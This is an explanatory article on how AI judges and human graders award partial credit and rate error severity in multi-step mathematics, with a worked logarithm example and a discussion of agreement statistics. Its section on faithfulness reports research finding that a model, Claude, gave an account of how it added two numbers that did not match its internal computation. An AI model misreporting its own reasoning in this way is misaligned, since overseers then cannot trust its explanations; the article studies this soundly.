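# Grading partial credit and error severity when an AI judges multi-step work

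## What partial credit and error severity mean

Partial credit is a mark between zero and full marks for work that is partly right. Examiners in mathematics, physics, engineering and programming give it because a long solution can go wrong in one line and be right everywhere else. To give it fairly, a grader has to find each error and judge its severity, meaning how serious it is. Few examiners would deduct as many marks for a wrong sum on the last line as for a false rule on the first.

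Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this grading. An AI judge is a language model that reads a solution and returns a mark, usually with reasons.

### What an AI judge does

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a problem and a candidate proof, looks for errors in the reasoning, and assigns a grade from 0 to 7, the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The judge may also receive a reference solution, which is a known correct solution for comparison, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns marks, what loses them and what caps the total for that problem. The paper covers judges with both aids and judges with neither.

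*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. One mark goes to reducing the problem to a simpler case, two to a counting argument, two to showing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two to the lemma that finishes the proof. A flawed lemma caps the total at 5, a proof that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3, and a minor gap loses 1 mark. Merely stating theorems earns nothing. The paper's human experts treated such schemes as a guide, so a valid proof by another route could still earn its marks.

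The most familiar use for an AI judge is marking schoolwork. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports on Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry, with English, history and social studies to follow. Markly helps mark essays, but most of the evidence on derivations and proofs comes from AI research.

When an AI judges multi-step work, the marks often feed benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built two automatic graders for Olympiad problems. One extracts the final answer and compares it with the known answer. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions, so checking final answers was close to a solved problem in 2025. The other reads a whole proof alongside a reference solution and grading guidelines, but Luong and colleagues did not trust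 it enough to replace human experts for their main results.

A judge can also choose among candidates. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, a model wrote 16 proofs for each problem and a judge picked the best. The picks averaged 4.14 out of 7 when the judge marked from 0 to 7, 2.48 when a simple judge marked only right or wrong, and 4.62 when human marks were used to choose. One likely reason is that a right-or-wrong judge cannot rank two failed proofs, and hard problems produce mostly failed proofs. That judge was also naive in other ways, so the finer scale may not account for the whole gain.

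Finally, developers use marks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their comparison model 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An AI judge can give a more fine-grained reward. The judge instructions in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) allow a low score for reasoning that reaches the correct answer but is unsupported, incoherent or mathematically invalid. If the judge misjudges how severe an error is, training can pass that mistake on to the model.

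### Kinds of error

A slip is an error in carrying out the right idea, such as a wrong sum or sign. A conceptual error is using a false rule, or a true rule where it does not apply. Mathematics teaching has long made this distinction. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, describes slips as sporadic mistakes that experts and novices both make and readily correct. He contrasts them with systematic errors, which a wrong underlying belief causes a pupil to repeat whenever the same circumstances arise.

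Olivier's version is about the pupil's thinking, and a judge with only one solution cannot tell whether a mistake would recur. Ganesan and Dindyal (2014) faced this problem in *An Investigation of Students' Errors in Logarithms*, which tested 89 students in Singapore. One student had written a multiplication sign where an addition sign belonged. The researchers attributed this to carelessness only after looking at his answers to similar problems, whereas an AI judge usually has to rely on the line itself.

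An omission is a missing step or check that the solution needs. Ganesan and Dindyal found that students commonly solved an equation by basically correct steps but never checked whether the values they found satisfied it. In their sample, 49 students did this, while 63 misused a law of logarithms. In the top third of the class, 24 students failed to check and 9 misused a law; in the bottom third, 7 failed to check and 31 misused a law. Ganesan and Dindyal suggest that the stronger students were overconfident. Students who get the law wrong may also never reach a false value to check. Either way, the kind of error provided information about the student that a count of errors would have lost.

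A lucky correct answer is a correct final answer that rests on an invalid argument. Many papers, including *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), call it a false positive. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4.

A wrong method can keep giving right answers for a long time. Olivier discusses pupils who compare decimals as if they were whole numbers, so they think 0.532 is larger than 0.62 because 532 is larger than 62. They get every question right as long as the decimals have the same length, and neither they nor their teacher has any reason to suspect the rule. Ganesan and Dindyal interviewed a student who had given a correct answer in the test without showing any working. The student gave the same answer in the interview, but explained it wrongly.

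### One equation, four flawed solutions

Take the equation log₂(x) + log₂(3x − 4) = 2. The number log₂(x) is the power of 2 that equals x, so log₂(8) = 3. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, which turns the equation into

x(3x − 4) = 2² = 4, hence 3x² − 4x − 4 = 0.

The quadratic formula gives x = (4 ± √(16 + 48))/6 = (4 ± 8)/6, so the roots are 2 and −2/3. Only positive numbers have real logarithms, and 3x − 4 is positive only when x is greater than 4/3. That rules out −2/3 and leaves x = 2.

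Now suppose that four solvers each go wrong once.

Solution A makes a slip when it adds 16 + 48 and gets 54. The other steps are correct, including the rejection of the negative root, and the answer comes out at about 1.89.

Solution B adds the two arguments of the logarithms instead of multiplying them, which gives x + (3x − 4) = 4, and so x = 2. The answer is correct even though the rule is false, because both arguments equal 2 when x = 2, and 2 + 2 is the same as 2 × 2. If the right-hand side of the logarithmic equation were 5 instead of 2, the true solution would be 4, but B's method would give 9. False rules like this are a known problem in the topic. Chua and Wood (2005), in *Working with Logarithms*, tested 81 secondary students and traced many of their errors to over-generalised rules of algebra.

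Solution C uses a valid method to find both roots, then keeps −2/3 as a second answer. That number satisfies the quadratic, but log₂(−2/3) is not a real number. The error is an omission because the solution lacks the check that would have ruled out this root.

Solution D drops a minus sign and writes the second root as 2/3 instead of −2/3. It then rejects 2/3 because it is below 4/3. The correct root would have been rejected for the same reason, so the error does not affect the final answer of 2.

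Two simple grading rules don't require judging how severe an error is. One is to grade only the final answer, and the other is to fail any solution that contains an error.

| Solution | Error | Final answer | Check the answer only | Fail any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 + 48 = 54 | about 1.89 | fail | fail |
| B | adds the arguments | 2 | pass | fail |
| C | keeps −2/3 | 2 and −2/3 | fail | fail |
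| D | writes 2/3 for −2/3, then rejects it | 2 | pass | fail |

Checking only the final answer passes the solver who does not know the law of logarithms and fails the one who slips when adding 16 and 48. Failing every solution that contains an error avoids this, but it treats all four alike. Both rules give B and D the same result. Mang and colleagues also apply the label "false positive" to both kinds of error. They catalogued 131 flaws in one small model's correctly answered solutions, of which 22 were numerical coincidences like B's and 15 were errors that, like D's, did not affect the answer. A published false-positive rate can therefore include many harmless errors.

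The choice of rule matters for a large share of real model output. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and judged every step. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step, so the two rules disagree on half of them. In the solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, but neither rule gives any credit for them.

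Two grading methods can give the same total while crediting different solutions. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) tested several models on 50 problems and counted right answers with wrong solutions separately from right solutions spoiled by a small calculation error. The model o1-preview had 30 fully correct solutions and two of each mixed kind. An answer check would credit it with 32 problems, including the two with wrong solutions. A grader who forgave calculation slips but rejected bad arguments would also credit 32, but would include the two with calculation errors instead.

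The marks that A, B, C and D should each keep depend on how a grader ranks the errors and what the marking scheme rewards.

### Valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

Everything so far concerns whether written reasoning is valid, meaning that the steps follow from one another and support the answer. Reasoning is faithful when the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's written steps and checking whether its answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably not relying on the steps. Models relied heavily on the written steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others.

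Reasoning can be valid without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The tracing showed something else: one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. As an argument that the sum is 95, the explanation is fine. As an account of what happened, it is wrong. (On a different problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps and the traced computation did match.)

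Solution B can supply the opposite case. If a model really does add the arguments, solve 4x − 4 = 4 and report 2, its steps are faithful but invalid. If another model recalled the answer 2 first and wrote the same lines afterwards, its steps would be neither faithful nor valid. The text is identical in both cases, so a judge that reads only the text can assess whether the steps are valid but not whether they are faithful.

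In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label whether the reasoning of four models was faithful. The experts called the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong answers. These counts need care because nobody can observe a model's real process directly, so the experts relied on signs in the text. More than half of their "unfaithful" labels went to reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, much of which a mathematics examiner would call invalid rather than unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead measures how far a model's predictions depend on its earlier steps, and finds no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

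Differences in terminology can mislead anyone who compares papers. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) says there is no consensus on what faithful reasoning is, and uses two definitions. The first requires the model's steps and answer to match the correct ones. The second also requires the answer to depend on the written step, so that altering the step alters the answer. The paper points out that matching the correct chain cannot distinguish real step-by-step work from an explanation made up afterwards.

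Several papers on training use "faithful" in the matching sense, or close to it. The "Faithful Reasoning Rate" in Xie and colleagues is the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong step. Their method raised this rate from 34.5% to 46.7% on a set of competition problems. That is a gain in valid reasoning, but it leaves open whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Mang and colleagues likewise discuss unsound solutions as unfaithful reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) instead calls a step faithful if it is true to the documents supplied with the question. By that standard, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

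An explanation can be persuasive without being valid or faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) discusses Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier distinction between faithful explanations and plausible ones, meaning those that satisfy a human reader. Plausible writing can mislead a judge too, since B's three tidy lines look better than A's square root of 54.

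## How people grade the same work, and how far they agree

Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its marks with human marks, so the result depends partly on how closely people agree. Two people marking the same solution nearly always agree on whether the final answer is right, but they agree much less on how many marks a flawed solution should get.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose Ruth and Tom both mark the same ten scripts from each of two exam papers, giving each script a score out of 7. Scripts on the mixed paper range from hopeless to perfect, while almost everyone does badly on the hard paper.

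| Script | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed paper, Ruth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixed paper, Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Hard paper, Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard paper, Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Write r for Ruth's mark on a script, t for Tom's, and n for the number of scripts. On the mixed paper, the simplest measures come out as follows:

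- Exact agreement is the share of scripts with t = r, here 7 out of 10.
- Agreement within one mark is the share with |t − r| ≤ 1, here 9 out of 10.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is Σ|t − r| / n, the average distance between the two marks, here 4/10 = 0.4.
- Signed bias is Σ(t − r) / n, here 2/10 = +0.2, so Tom is slightly more generous than Ruth.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement with what chance would produce, and squares each gap so that large ones count for more. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, a paper on grading competition proofs, give the standard formula:

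QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that got i from one grader and j from the other, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the graders handed out their usual marks at random, and K is the number of possible marks. The (K − 1)² cancels, so the statistic is 1 minus a ratio of two averages. The numerator is the average squared gap between the two marks on the same script, and the denominator is the average squared gap when each of Ruth's marks is paired with every one of Tom's. On the mixed paper this gives 1 − 0.6/12.3 = 0.95. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

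Any of these measures can mislead when used alone. Exact agreement treats a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 0 against a 7. Signed bias can be zero for a grader whose large errors in both directions cancel out. Agreement within one mark can be high for a grader who doesn't read the scripts. Mahdavi and colleagues took human-marked AI solutions to 2025 Olympiad problems from the site MathArena and removed most of the zeros to balance the set. Giving every solution in that set the most common mark would still land within one mark of the human grader 56% of the time, though its QWK would be exactly 0.

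### How skewed marks distort agreement

The hard paper has the same gaps between marks as the mixed paper, but on different scripts. Both papers therefore have the same exact agreement (70%), agreement within one mark (90%), MAE (0.4) and signed bias (+0.2). But QWK falls from 0.95 on the mixed paper to −0.11 on the hard paper, which is slightly worse than chance.

QWK falls because nearly all the marks are zero, so random pairing would also produce small gaps. The average squared gap is 0.54 under random pairing, while the actual one is 0.6. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* includes a real case in which two raters agreed on 89% of diagnoses of antisocial personality disorder, which was rare in the sample, but ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, was 0.441.

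The statistician Kilem Gwet designed alternatives that are less sensitive to skew. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he argues that raters guess only on cases they find hard, so a correction for chance shouldn't treat every rating as a possible guess. His coefficient AC1 has the form

(pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1).

In this formula, pₐ is the observed agreement, q is the number of categories, and πₖ is the share of ratings in category k, averaged over the two raters. When most ratings fall in one category, pₑ becomes small. AC1 was 0.870 for the personality disorder diagnoses.

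AC2, the version for ordered marks, gives partial weight to near agreement in pₐ and multiplies pₑ by the sum of all the weights divided by q. With quadratic weights (1 − wᵢⱼ), AC2 is 0.95 on the mixed paper and 0.98 on the hard one.

The AC2 of 0.98 seems too high. On the hard paper, Ruth gave credit to one script and Tom gave credit to two others, so no script got credit from both. Their marks were close but they didn't agree on which scripts were better, and AC2 correctly measures the first while QWK correctly reflects the second. The two scales aren't interchangeable either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa values to AC1.

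Mahdavi and colleagues also report an "AC2", but the formula in their paper is not Gwet's. It pools the two graders' mark distributions and otherwise works like QWK, which makes it an older coefficient called Scott's pi. In a worked example from Gwet's *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (2026), AC2 is 0.940 and Scott's pi is 0.892. The RefGrader formula gives 0.892 on the same data. On the hard paper it gives −0.15, so it doesn't solve the problem of skew. It can also never exceed QWK on the same marks, yet RefGrader reports an AC2 of 0.479 and a QWK of 0.427 for one data set, so at least one of those figures must come from another calculation.

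### How far human graders differ

In a study Starch and Elliott published in 1913, 138 high-school mathematics teachers marked the same geometry exam. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) gives the probable error of their marks as 7.5 out of 100, meaning that about half the marks lay within 7.5 points of the centre. The probable errors for two English papers in an earlier study were 4.0 and 4.8.

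Starch and Elliott had expected marks to be more consistent in mathematics. According to Meadows and Billington's review of marking research, Starch and Elliott blamed part of the spread in marks on untidy work, which some teachers penalised and others ignored. They also thought teachers from schools with different levels of achievement might apply different standards.

A smaller study by Starch, also from 1913, tried to separate the causes of disagreement. Ten instructors marked ten English exams, and their marks had a total probable error of 5.4. Starch attributed 2.2 of this to difficulty telling apart papers of nearly equal merit, 2.1 to different views of what mattered in a paper, and 1.0 to general harshness or leniency. So graders who are equally strict overall can still disagree about which faults matter.

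Three of the early studies that Brookhart and colleagues review found teachers fairly consistent. In one, Shriner had 25 algebra teachers mark 25 exams each. The median correlation between a teacher's marks and the average marks was 0.946. But correlation isn't affected by constant differences in marks, so a teacher who takes ten marks off everyone can still have a correlation of 1. Another early study, by Lauterbach, found that teachers gave quite different marks to the same paper but ranked the students reliably. Reliable ranking may be enough for awarding a prize, but deciding who passes also requires teachers to agree on the marks themselves.

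*The effects of selected student errors on the consistency of teacher grading* (Maxwell, 1982) provides the clearest evidence that people can find the same error and still disagree about how many marks to deduct for it. Maxwell gave 90 teachers in Newfoundland solutions to algebra word problems to grade. They located the errors 99.4% of the time and classified them slightly less consistently, but their marks varied much more. They generally deducted more for misuse of an algebraic property than for a mistake in computation, and more for an early error than for an equivalent late one. Maxwell found no conclusive link between the mark and whether the numerical answer was right.

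Graders can also differ widely on university proofs. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four mathematicians to score seven student proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. On five of the seven, the scores differed by at least 3 points. The professors broadly agreed about what makes a good proof. They valued logical correctness and clarity highly, and all gave notation and grammar little weight. Moore found that the hard part was judging how serious an error was and what the student had been thinking. Because the study had only four graders, it can't establish how common such large differences are.

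Some evidence suggests closer agreement. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) cites work by Weber and Czocher in which mathematicians largely agreed on which arguments were valid. They disagreed about unusual cases such as computer-aided proofs and proofs by diagram. The paper also cites a study that found high reliability when mathematicians compared pieces of student work instead of giving marks. Judging validity or choosing the better of two pieces may be easier than deciding whether a flawed proof deserves 4 or 7.

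### What graders assume about the writer

A grader sees only the written work and has to judge from it how much the solver understood. In *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades*, Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft (2011) asked 202 educators and scientists to mark the calculation from the previous section, in which a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Out of 5 marks, over 20% gave it 0, another 32% gave it full marks, and the rest were spread almost evenly from 1 to 4.

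The graders had sensible reasons. Those who gave 0 said that the student clearly couldn't simplify fractions and had been lucky. Some of those who gave 5 assumed that the student had divided properly and crossed out the wrong digits afterwards. Others thought it unfair to punish a student for showing a bad method when one who wrote only "1/4" might have used it too. (Over 77% of the graders gave the bare answer full marks.)

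Graders agreed more once they saw more of the student's work. The student's next two answers, reached by the same cancelling, were 25/75 = 2/7 and 13/39 = 1/9. Roughly 86% of graders then gave the set 5 marks or fewer out of 15. A similar share gave full marks to a student who showed three correct answers and no working.

Then Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft told the graders that the instructions had included "show all work". Almost 80% took marks off the student with three right answers, and almost 20% now ranked that student below the one with two wrong answers and a false method. Although the answers were the same, the graders had started to mark whether the student had followed instructions.

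Education researchers describe part of this problem as a question of who bears the burden of proof. Some instructors expect students to show that they understand, while others assume understanding unless the written work contradicts it. Henderson and colleagues (2004, cited in Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer, 2021) found that some instructors readily deducted marks for explicit mistakes but hesitated when a vague answer could be read as correct. Students graded this way can score higher by writing less, because they reveal fewer mistakes.

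Herridge and colleagues observed 29 chemistry instructors marking partly correct exam answers. In 41% of cases the instructor worked without an explicit marking scheme, and several couldn't explain their marks afterwards. One, asked why part of an answer had earned two points, said the choice felt "a little bit arbitrary". Eleven of the 29 showed that they wanted to find something to reward. Among experienced instructors, but not novices, marks correlated with whether they took the answer literally or inferred understanding beyond what was written.

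A grader's judgement can also depend on who they think wrote the work. Davies and colleagues interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about three short theorems. For each theorem, the researchers wrote a complete proof and a shortened version with small gaps, such as an undefined variable. The mathematicians generally approved of the shortened proof when it was first presented as a colleague's lecture material. Most were more critical when the researchers then attributed the same text to a student and asked for a mark out of 10. *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, focused on the variation in scores.

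Every participant saw the colleague's version first, so a second reading may account for part of the change. Asking participants whether a new author altered their opinion also invited them to change it. Still, the mathematicians' explanations suggest that the author mattered. One said she assumed by default that a colleague's proof would be correct. Another would accept a shortened proof from a student of real analysis but not from a beginner on a proof-writing course. Three said they would be stricter on homework than in an exam. These are reasonable policies for a teacher, but they make a mark hard to interpret on its own. An AI judge that doesn't know the course or the audience may disagree with the mark even if it has read the proof correctly.

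### What brings marks closer together

A shared marking scheme is an obvious way to reduce disagreement between graders. In a 1924 study that Brookhart and colleagues describe, Ashbaugh had 55 education students mark one arithmetic paper on three occasions. After he showed them the results, they discussed the pupil's work and agreed on a point scheme for each problem, and their marks became less spread out. The study doesn't show whether the discussion or the scheme helped more, because the students had both. They had also already marked the paper three times, and their marks had been converging before the discussion.

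Training graders may achieve little without agreed weights. Brimi's *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* reports on teachers who had learned a common list of writing traits but had to assign their own points to each trait. The 73 who marked out of 100 gave the same paper scores from 50 to 96. Agreement may be harder to get in English than in mathematics, but graders who have a list of mathematical errors without agreed deductions must also decide for themselves how much each error counts.

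Large exam systems also check their examiners during marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes the process there. Before live marking begins, senior examiners give selected answers a definitive mark. Examiners then mark these "seeds" among their other scripts, at a typical rate of about 5%, without being told which answers are seeds or what their definitive marks are.

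Ofqual's follow-up, *Marking consistency metrics: an update*, estimates the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade for a whole qualification. That probability ranges from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Mathematics now looks much more consistent than English, the reverse of what Starch and Elliott found. The two results measure different things, though, since a final grade combines many marks and small differences in those marks often leave it unchanged. According to the update, some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, in which case an examiner can miss the definitive mark without being wrong.

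In double marking, two people mark each script independently. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging the two marks halves the variance of the error and cuts its typical size by about 29%. Averaging does not remove a bias that both examiners share, such as a tendency to underrate an unusual method.

A coarser scale also raises agreement, partly because graders are more likely to agree by chance. Mahdavi and colleagues used four grades instead of the Olympiad's eight for their own annotations because they expected human graders to be less consistent on the finer scale. Two people choosing marks at random, with every mark equally likely, would land within one step of each other 62.5% of the time on a four-point scale and 34% of the time on an eight-point one. A high rate of agreement within one step is therefore weaker evidence of consistent grading on a short scale than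 on a longer one.

Checkbox grading breaks the decision into smaller parts. Exam designers write feedback items in advance and attach marks to them, the assessor ticks the items that apply, and the computer calculates the total. In one drawing question, a correctly placed point earned 1 mark, another earned 1.5, and drawing a whole line instead of a segment lost 0.5.

In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren tested whether assessors agree more when they can't see the marks attached to each item. Ten assessors marked the same 30 students on a ten-question mathematics exam run by the Flemish Exam Commission. Half the assessors marked the odd questions blind, and the other half marked the even questions blind. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that covers both the ticked items and the marks. Over the whole exam, agreement was 0.722 for blind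 grading and 0.698 for visible grading, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.224).

Blind grading did significantly better on three questions and visible grading on one. These results need some caution, because testing ten questions makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten to allow for this, only the result that favoured visible grading is still significant. Moons and Vandervieren suggest that this question had a complicated marking scheme, and that seeing the total helped assessors notice their own mistakes.

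In another question they analysed, the marking scheme had an item for a missing curly bracket, which deducted a third of the marks. Assessors who could see the deduction ticked the item much less often than those who couldn't, although both groups were marking the same students. Seeing the deduction seems to have made them less willing to report the error. So a human grader's error label may already include a judgement about how many marks the error should lose, and an AI judge that ticks the item whenever the bracket is missing could look too strict when it is only applying the scheme literally.

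The trial compared two kinds of checkbox grading but had no group that marked without checkboxes, so it can't show whether either kind produces better agreement than ordinary marking.

### People agree on the answer more than on the logic

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) looked at how far human graders agree on the kind of work that AI judges are now expected to mark. The benchmark consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades the models' solutions to it, giving 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. The same mathematician also answers eight yes-or-no questions about each solution, such as whether it contains a conceptual error.

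To check how reliable the grading was, the researchers had several people independently grade solutions to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements to compare.

| Merit | Agreement | Fault | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | Invented facts or references | 74.4% |
| Grasp of the problem | 81.5% | Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | Slip in calculation | 70.4% |
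| Creative insight | 68.9% | Faulty logic | 66.7% |

The graders nearly always agreed on whether the end result was correct, but in a third of the pairs they disagreed about whether the logic was wrong. Surprisingly, they agreed only a little more often about calculation errors. One possible reason is that two graders could find the same mistake but classify it differently. The grading interface had a prompt for graders to write down their own conventions, such as counting matrix errors as calculation errors and theory errors as logic errors.

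These percentages are not corrected for chance. If two graders each ticked a box at random for 10% of solutions, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly by both leaving it blank. The reliability analysis doesn't include how often graders ticked each box, so it's impossible to calculate kappa from these figures, but correcting for chance could only lower them.

The main text of the paper gives agreement on the overall progress score as about 90%, but this is the share of paired scores within one point of each other on a four-point scale (89.6%). Exact agreement was 56.2%. A one-point gap can separate major progress from a complete solution, and benchmark results often depend on that distinction.

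The official marks may be better than this analysis suggests. Schmitt and colleagues found that second graders sometimes rejected a solution because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The author of a problem usually knows the area better, so some of the measured disagreement reflects the second graders' lesser expertise rather than uncertainty about the proofs.

### Judging the judge by the human gap

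An AI judge's mean absolute error (MAE) of 1 mark is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the agreement between people marking the same scripts under the same instructions. If two examiners typically differ by a mark, a judge that differs from one of them by a mark may be doing as well as anyone could expect. If the examiners agree more closely than that, the same MAE could mean the judge is poor.

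Suppose each examiner's mark is a consensus mark plus a personal error, and that these errors are unrelated, equally large and zero on average. If the average squared gap between two examiners is 2, each examiner's error contributes 1. A judge that always gave the consensus mark would therefore still show an average squared gap of 1 from a single examiner. A judge with a gap of 2 is about as accurate as another examiner. If the gap is 5, the judge's error contributes 4, four times as much as an examiner's. Comparing the judge with the average of two examiners would reduce the human contribution from 1 to 0.5 and give a more precise test of the judge.

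The assumption that the judge's errors are unrelated to the examiner's can easily fail. For example, both may score confident prose too highly. That shared error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the judge looks better than it is. The baseline also depends on how competent the human graders are. If two graders don't know the relevant theorems, matching the gap between them is weak evidence that the judge grades well.

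A judge that ignored the solutions and gave each one the average mark would have an MAE of 1.87 on the MathArena set that Mahdavi and colleagues used, because marks there differ from their mean by 1.87 on average. A judge with an MAE of 1.7 would therefore have gained very little accuracy from reading the solutions.

Both comparisons should use solutions that need partial credit. If nine scripts in ten are blank or perfect, people and AI judges will agree on those nine, and average agreement will be high even if they disagree on the tenth. Signed bias also needs checking on partial-credit solutions, because random errors tend to cancel over many scripts, while a habit of giving incomplete proofs an extra mark does not.

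## Deciding how serious an error is

The teachers in Maxwell's study found nearly every error but still gave different marks, partly because "serious" can mean several things. A grader can judge an error by its cause, its effect on the conclusion, the work needed to repair the solution, or whether it states a false general rule. These criteria can rank the same errors differently.

### Four tests of severity

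Under the cause test, a slip is less serious than a conceptual error, because the solver who slipped had the right idea.

Under the effect test, an error is serious if it changes the final answer or leaves a correct answer unsupported, as solution B's false rule for adding logarithms does. In a proof, the solver knows the conclusion from the start, so only the loss of support matters.

The repair test measures an error's severity by the size of the smallest change that would make the solution correct. Changing a digit is a small repair, while finding a new idea is a large one. The test would help explain why Maxwell's teachers were harsher on early errors, since more lines usually depend on them.

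Under the false-rule test, an error is serious if it asserts something general that is untrue, because the same rule will spoil other problems.

| Solution | Likely cause | Effect on the conclusion | Repair | False general rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16 + 48 = 54 | slip | wrong answer | correct the sum and redo the arithmetic after it | no |
| B: adds the arguments | conceptual error | right answer, no support | replace the key step and everything after it | yes: log a + log b = log(a + b) |
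| C: keeps −2/3 | unclear | a false answer beside the true one | add a one-line check and drop the root | unclear |
| D: writes 2/3 for −2/3 | slip | none | restore a minus sign | no |

B looks harmless if only the final answer counts, but it is the worst of the four by the other tests. D is harmless or nearly harmless by every test.

C is hard to classify. The solver may have forgotten to check the roots, which is an oversight, or may believe the false general rule that every root of the quadratic must also solve the original equation. The written work looks the same in either case. The same problem arises whenever someone applies a true theorem without its conditions, because a grader can always restate the mistake as a false theorem with the conditions left out.

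The cause test and the false-rule test give similar results for these four solutions, but they can also conflict. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of engineering problems for testing models, and the October 2026 version of the paper includes a useful example. The hydraulic radius of a water channel is the area of the flow, A, divided by the length of channel wall it touches, P. The researchers changed one line of a correct solution to "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula is inverted, but the numbers are still divided in the correct order.

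That line states a false general rule, but the calculation suggests that the solver knew the right one. The error doesn't affect the answer, and swapping two letters fixes it. When three AI judges saw the line on its own, GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 called it a conceptual error and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not.

Judges often fail to notice when a solution misstates a rule. Gull and colleagues planted 60 such errors in solutions with correct answers, and the best of four judges caught 22. The same judge caught 52 of 60 planted arithmetic errors. So the false-rule test gives the most weight to errors that judges are bad at finding.

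Which test to use depends on what the mark is for. A teacher deciding what to teach next needs to know what caused the error, while an engineer about to use the number mostly cares whether it's right. Someone choosing solutions to train a model on would naturally worry about false rules. A single severity label doesn't show which test produced it, so a judge would do better to answer the four questions separately and let whoever uses the marks decide how to weight the answers.

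### Slips and bugs

The cause test has a long history in mathematics education. In the mid-1970s the Australian language educator M. Anne Newman proposed that anyone who answers a written mathematics question goes through five stages: reading the words, understanding them, choosing the mathematics ("transformation"), carrying it out ("process skills"), and writing down the answer. An interviewer takes the pupil back through the question to find the first stage where the pupil went wrong. Newman put errors from unknown factors into a separate category, "Careless".

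Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, report on interviews with 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia who had answered 24 questions. Most errors occurred before the pupils began calculating. Errors in carrying out the mathematics made up only 3% of the Malaysian total and 14% of the Australian total. Transformation errors made up 46% and 44%, and careless errors 18% and 24%.

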